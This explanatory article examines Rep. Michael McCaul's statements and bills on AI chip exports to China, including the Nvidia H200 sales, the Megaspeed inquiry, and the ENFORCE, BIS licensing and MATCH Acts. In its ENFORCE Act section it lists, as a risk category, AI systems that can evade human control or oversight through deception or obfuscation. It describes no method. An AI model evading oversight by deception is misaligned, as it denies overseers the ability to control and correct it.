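Early in 2025, McCaul told a House hearing that he saw "no reason in the world" for an American company to sell China "military-grade AI technology", according to the research firm Kharon. But he appears to have made no public statement when the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales that July, although the chip was the kind of workaround he had warned about in October 2023. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, did object, writing in a letter to Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

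Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, the same day his Justice Department said it had broken up a ring smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Reuters reported the next day that China hardliners and Democrats had condemned the decision. McCaul appears to have said nothing about it in public that month.

At the committee's hearing on 14 January 2026, the day after the administration released the H200 rule, McCaul said, "You cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China." He did not mention the H200, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, so it is unclear whether he counted that commercial chip as military-grade. Many other Republicans were just as careful. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reported that most avoided criticising the sales in public, while some complained in private.

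A week later the committee voted on Mast's AI Overwatch Act. The bill would treat advanced AI chips rather like weapons, whose sale abroad Congress has reviewed since 1976. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports to China, Russia and several other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

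The version before the committee also set two limits on chip power. Exporters would need a licence to sell chips above the lower limit, and could not sell chips above the higher limit to countries of concern. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, said this would keep Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips from China for at least two years. The bill did not ban the H200, but Sacks still opposed the bill, agreeing with a social media post that said it would handicap Trump.

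The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted no and Darrell Issa voted present, so McCaul either voted for it or missed the vote. He probably voted for it, because he had become a cosponsor by early February, after Mast's announcement of the bill left him off the list. BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) lists him as a cosponsor.

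At the same meeting, the committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment from Gabe Amo, a Democrat, stating that selling H200s to China endangers national security. If McCaul voted, he presumably joined his fellow Republicans in opposing it, although the statement was much milder than his own remarks in December.

McCaul told CBS in an interview taped on 3 December, published in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), that he had warned about the administration's decision to license Nvidia's and AMD's sales a year earlier. The claim is partly true. He publicly opposed selling China "military-grade" AI before and after the H200 decision, and he backed a bill that would have let Congress review the sales. But other China hawks criticised the decision when Trump announced it, and he did not.

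Don Bacon, another Republican in the interview, said that his party's heavy losses in the November 2026 election had helped change its tone towards the administration. McCaul was also a month from leaving Congress by then and had less to lose.

### The Nvidia inquiry

Congress began investigating Nvidia in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia's chips. According to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026), the US government reportedly believes the Megaspeed executive spied for China. House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified to the Senate two days later.

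KPRC AM 950 reported that after the House session McCaul called the sales "borderline treason and espionage" and said the big question was how much damage "tens of billions of dollars" of chips had done. He also called it a "national security risk" that Trump had intervened to restore Huang as chief executive after the board removed him. In the CBS interview, McCaul said he had once met Huang privately and warned him about selling advanced AI chips. He accused Huang of selling national security to China through a shell corporation whose chief executive was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

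McCaul conflated licensed sales with diversion through a front company. BIS licensed the chips for Tencent and Alibaba, so if those sales harmed the country, the administration shares the blame and "treason" is the wrong word for what Nvidia did. Diversion would be illegal, and Nvidia's responsibility for it would depend on what the company knew. The dollar figure is also hard to check because the licence data do not cover deliveries.

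The shell company was apparently Megaspeed, though Mollenkamp describes it as a technology company and Nvidia customer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did say that the files it released include requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for sales to Chinese companies. But the committee called them only "possible" fronts, and Nvidia would be unlikely to send requests to BIS if it were trying to hide a scheme from the agency.

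Huang denied that the Megaspeed executive was a spy and said he had never given her sensitive information. He admitted that some chips had reached China but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). In the Senate, he blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain (Touchberry, 2026, *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*). Mast accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, 2026, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*).

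A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). That counts against McCaul's language but does not clear the company, because the government was still investigating whether chips had gone to restricted countries. Some of the missing evidence may be in the Commerce Department's files. A Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia, and members of both parties want to know whether officials contacted the company about Megaspeed.

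## What would McCaul's bills change?

McCaul's export-control bills would give BIS new powers and make it explain more of what it does, but they would not ban the sale of any AI chip. The tougher measures before Congress in December 2026 come from other members. McCaul says one of his bills would have stopped much of the Nvidia affair, but the bill's text doesn't support that claim.

His most successful technology bill, the CHIPS for America Act, aimed to get companies to build chip factories in the United States. He introduced it in June 2020 with Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. Congress put the bill's grant and research programmes into the fiscal 2021 defence policy law (the NDAA) but did not fund them until August 2022, when it provided about $52 billion. Companies that took the money had to agree not to significantly expand chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older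 kinds of chip.

### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 McCaul turned from chips to the AI systems that run on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the ENFORCE Act said that BIS could already stop exports of the most advanced chips and the tools that make them, but had no clear authority over the AI systems themselves. An American company could therefore sell its most powerful model to China without applying for a licence.

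The *ENFORCE Act* (2024) would have changed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) mainly by giving the President two powers. The first was to control what American people and companies do anywhere in the world in connection with a "covered" AI system. The second was to require them to get a licence to export such a system or to help someone design, build, use or repair one. Both powers would also have applied to "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government had identified as essential to national security.

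An AI system would be covered if it was very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to be. The bill gave three examples:

- The system makes it much easier to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It finds and exploits software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets.
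- It can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards against misuse would not exempt a system. BIS could also cover a model that had not yet shown any of these abilities if it resembled, or performed as well as, models that had unexpectedly developed them.

This wording closely follows President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which named the same three dangers. The order applied only to models above a certain size, while the bill had no size limit. McCaul rarely mentions the third danger, and his bill would have done little about it inside the United States, where an American company could still have built and used such a system.

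The definition was temporary, and the Commerce Secretary would have had a year to write a permanent one after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The bill allowed controls but did not require them. Under it, the President "may" require a licence, and the committee's summary confirms that BIS would not have had to use the new authority.

McCaul promised his committee that the bill would not affect open-source models, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but the text has no exemption for them. The bill would have allowed licence requirements even for items that ECRA does not otherwise control, which could include a model that anyone can download. It would also have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which stops presidents from using emergency powers to block exports of information unless export-control law already covers them. The committee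 said this replaced a reference to a repealed law, but the new wording would have let more export controls override that protection.

A licence requirement would be especially hard on developers of open models. They can't choose who downloads a model once it is published, so requiring a licence for China would amount to a ban on publishing. But a model that helped people make biological weapons would reach China as soon as its developer posted it, so exempting open models would greatly weaken the law. McCaul avoided choosing between the two by promising an exemption that his bill did not contain.

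The bill also gave researchers reason to worry. ECRA treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so an American lab might have needed licences for some of its own staff. The bill did not limit its controls to work with China. BIS could have confined them to cases such as collaborations with Chinese military labs, the committee's example, but the bill did not require it to.

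The bill's backers also said, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, that it would give BIS no authority over existing systems. But the bill's text has no such cut-off and would cover any system that met the definition, regardless of when it was released.

The committee's 43–3 vote sent the ENFORCE Act to the full House, the trade publication MeriTalk reported, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. McCaul does not appear to have introduced a later version. Later that month, BIS used existing law to control the weights of the most advanced closed models in its AI Diffusion Rule. The bill would therefore have been most useful in defending such a rule in court.

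### Would it have stopped the Nvidia affair?

In a December 2026 CBS interview, McCaul said that the "Enforce Act" would have stopped much of the conduct at issue, but that it had not got through the Senate as part of the NDAA, according to ChinaTechNews' paraphrase in *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). He had complained about both sales that the government had licensed and chips that reached China through a front company.

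One case is a licensed sale of H200s by Nvidia to a Chinese internet company. The H200 is a general-purpose processor and almost certainly not a covered AI system under the ENFORCE Act, although the bill's definition includes "hardware" implementations of AI. McCaul could argue that selling chips to a Chinese lab supports the development of a covered system, and the bill would have let the President control such support. But BIS already requires a licence for the sale, and the administration was willing to grant it. The bill would have given the administration a second way to require that licence.

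BIS's January 2026 rule sets loose limits on these sales. It caps them at half of each chip's US sales, which the legal publication Lawfare calculates would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Congress could have stopped that by setting a lower cap or banning the sales, but the ENFORCE Act did neither.

A shell company in Singapore might receive Nvidia's chips and ship them on to China. Shipping them there without a licence is already illegal. The bill's new powers covered "United States persons", so they would not normally have applied to the Singaporean company. They would have applied to Nvidia, but BIS could already require a licence for sales to Singapore, and began doing so in November 2026. The bill also did not provide for inspectors, chip tracking or heavier penalties.

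It might have helped in one case, where American engineers or an American cloud company were helping a Chinese lab train a dangerous model on the diverted chips. BIS could then have required a licence for that help. But it would first have needed to know about the training, and front companies are meant to keep the government from finding out.

The strongest evidence against McCaul's claim is his own statement, when he introduced the bill in May 2024, that the government "has the tools it needs to keep critical hardware" from adversaries' militaries and lacks them only for software.

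McCaul may have been thinking of a different bill. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes two that fit his complaint much better. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over the licensed sales, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced AI processors to prevent smuggling. But McCaul said he had introduced the bill he was describing, and neither of these was his. In June 2026 he offered another export-control bill as an amendment to the NDAA, but it would not have stopped either kind of sale.

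### Private letters and public rules

That bill, the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act (H.R. 8284), mainly targets private "is informed" letters. In *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026), McCaul called these letters "shadow regulations" and complained that a company can receive one while its competitor keeps selling. He said the bill would require that the letters become public rules.

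The version he offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is weaker. The deadline would start only when BIS issued a licence or other authorisation under a letter, not when it sent the letter. BIS would then have 60 days to publish either a regulation or the letter itself, or the letter would lapse. If BIS refused every application, it could keep the letter private indefinitely. Publishing a letter to Nvidia would let AMD read it but would not necessarily bind AMD.

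BIS uses letters because they are fast. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, with immediate effect. If BIS had announced a rule in advance, Chinese buyers could have stocked up. Nvidia told investors about the letter within days, warning that about $400 million of quarterly sales was at risk. BIS published its general controls on advanced chips on 7 October. The six weeks of uneven treatment were a fairly minor drawback, given that the letter prevented a rush of orders.

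McCaul's bill would not have interfered with the 2022 controls. The government authorised some of Nvidia's exports around the start of September 2022, so BIS would have had until about the end of October to publish, and it did so more than three weeks before then. The H20 would have been a harder test. BIS approved sales in August 2025, so under the bill it would have had to publish by October. If it had missed the deadline, the letter and its licence requirement would have lapsed, which is a strange penalty for a China hawk to propose. Automatic publication would keep the control in force and still inform competitors.

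McCaul also said the bill would give the Defense, State and Energy Departments a permanent role. The amendment would put licences under these letters through the same review as other licences and make BIS consult the three departments before publishing. The departments would still have no vote on whether to send a letter. The bill would also leave the Operating Committee's chair able to overrule them, a power that McCaul's 90-day review had criticised.

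The amendment would give BIS 90 days to publish the standards and factors that licensing officers should consider when they apply the "presumption of denial." BIS would have to show them to Congress a week before publication. This would answer McCaul's old complaint that nobody had defined the phrase, but BIS could define it as leniently as it liked. The amendment would therefore do much less than the press release accompanying McCaul's remarks claimed, which was that the bill would "enforce a 'presumption of denial' standard" for exports of sensitive technology. McCaul's speech for the bill did not mention the presumption.

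His changes to the technical advisory committees are more substantial. These committees advise BIS on what to control, and he said that industry alone had filled them. The amendment would require eight committees, on subjects from computing to biotechnology, each with industry specialists, national security experts and academics. They would meet at least every 120 days and report to Congress and the departments every year, and BIS would publish their members' names. McCaul said the amendment "mandates a balance", but it sets no quota for each group, so industry could still hold most of the seats.

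Finally, BIS would have 120 days to report to Congress on its January 2025 "foundry rule", which requires chip factories to check more carefully whom they are producing for. BIS wrote the rule after chips that Taiwan's TSMC had made for another Chinese customer were found in Huawei's AI processors. Congress could learn from the report whether the checks are working, though the report would not prevent a repeat.

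### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) could do more to slow Chinese chipmaking than any other bill McCaul backs. Sponsored by Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, it covers the machines that make chips. American toolmakers face strict limits on sales to China, and McCaul complains that foreign competitors take the business they lose. The bill would give the administration 150 days to persuade allies to match the American controls. If the allies refused, the United States would restrict their toolmakers' sales itself, using its jurisdiction over the American technology in the machines.

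McCaul's account of the problem's history is unreliable. He said that the first Trump administration got the Dutch and Japanese governments to sign an "ironclad" agreement to keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. But Tokyo Electron doesn't make lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It makes machines for other steps, such as coating and etching the wafers.

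The publicly known facts about the agreement are also more modest. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019 and did not renew it. This was a major success, because only ASML makes these machines and the most advanced chips are very hard to produce without them. But no signed agreement from that period appears to be public. McCaul said he took part in the talks, so he may know of a confidential one.

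He then said that the Biden administration had relied on trust and that the allies had not followed. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan put controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and in September the Dutch began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation below extreme ultraviolet. The three governments did not publish their understanding, so outsiders can't tell how binding it was, but it clearly covered more equipment than the 2019 decision.

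McCaul is right that gaps remained. The allies' lists did not match the American one exactly, ASML could still deliver many machines before the end of 2023, and foreign companies kept servicing tools in China that Americans could not service. Servicing matters because these machines need constant maintenance and spare parts, so even a Chinese factory that had stocked up on tools before the controls would suffer if nobody came to repair them.

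Allied governments object mainly to Washington deciding what their companies may sell. The Dutch trade minister said in November 2022 that her country would not simply copy the American measures. The sales are also worth a lot of money. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Japan also has to worry about retaliation, since its carmakers depend on Chinese minerals. China rejects the whole approach, and its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

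The bill's threat is credible because ASML's machines depend on American parts, including light sources made in California. But American chip factories depend on ASML just as much, which limits how much pressure Washington can put on the company. Using the threat often would also give foreign toolmakers a reason to design machines without American parts. The 150 days of talks are therefore the better half of the bill, and the fallback is most useful as a threat that the United States doesn't have to carry out.

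### Where the bills stand in December 2026

| Bill | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS for America Act | Supports chip factories and research in the United States | Became law in the fiscal 2021 NDAA |
| ENFORCE Act | Lets BIS control exports of AI systems | Expired in January 2025 |
| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | Makes BIS publish more and widens its sources of advice | Not among the three bills that leaders agreed to add to the NDAA |
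| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match US controls on chipmaking tools | One of the three |

The other two are the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In July, all three were reported to be going into the Senate's NDAA, but they still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, the day Huang testified to his committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote the next day that the bills needed no other approval after Scott's and that the text of the NDAA could appear within days.

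Both bills changed during negotiations. The AI Overwatch Act would now keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, from China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would now require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China, which an earlier version would have banned.

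The deal between leaders has not yet become law. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The company has less to lose this time because it has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

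Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants its military spending and money for the Iran war. That is likely but not certain, since Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which contained McCaul's CHIPS for America Act. It became law only because two-thirds of each house voted to override him.

Even then, much would depend on the president. McCaul agreed when his CBS interviewer pointed out that the administration would still have to enforce any new law. The 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would give officials less discretion than most of the package, because Congress would have made the decision. But under the MATCH Act's softened servicing rule, the executive branch would decide case by case, as it did with the H200.
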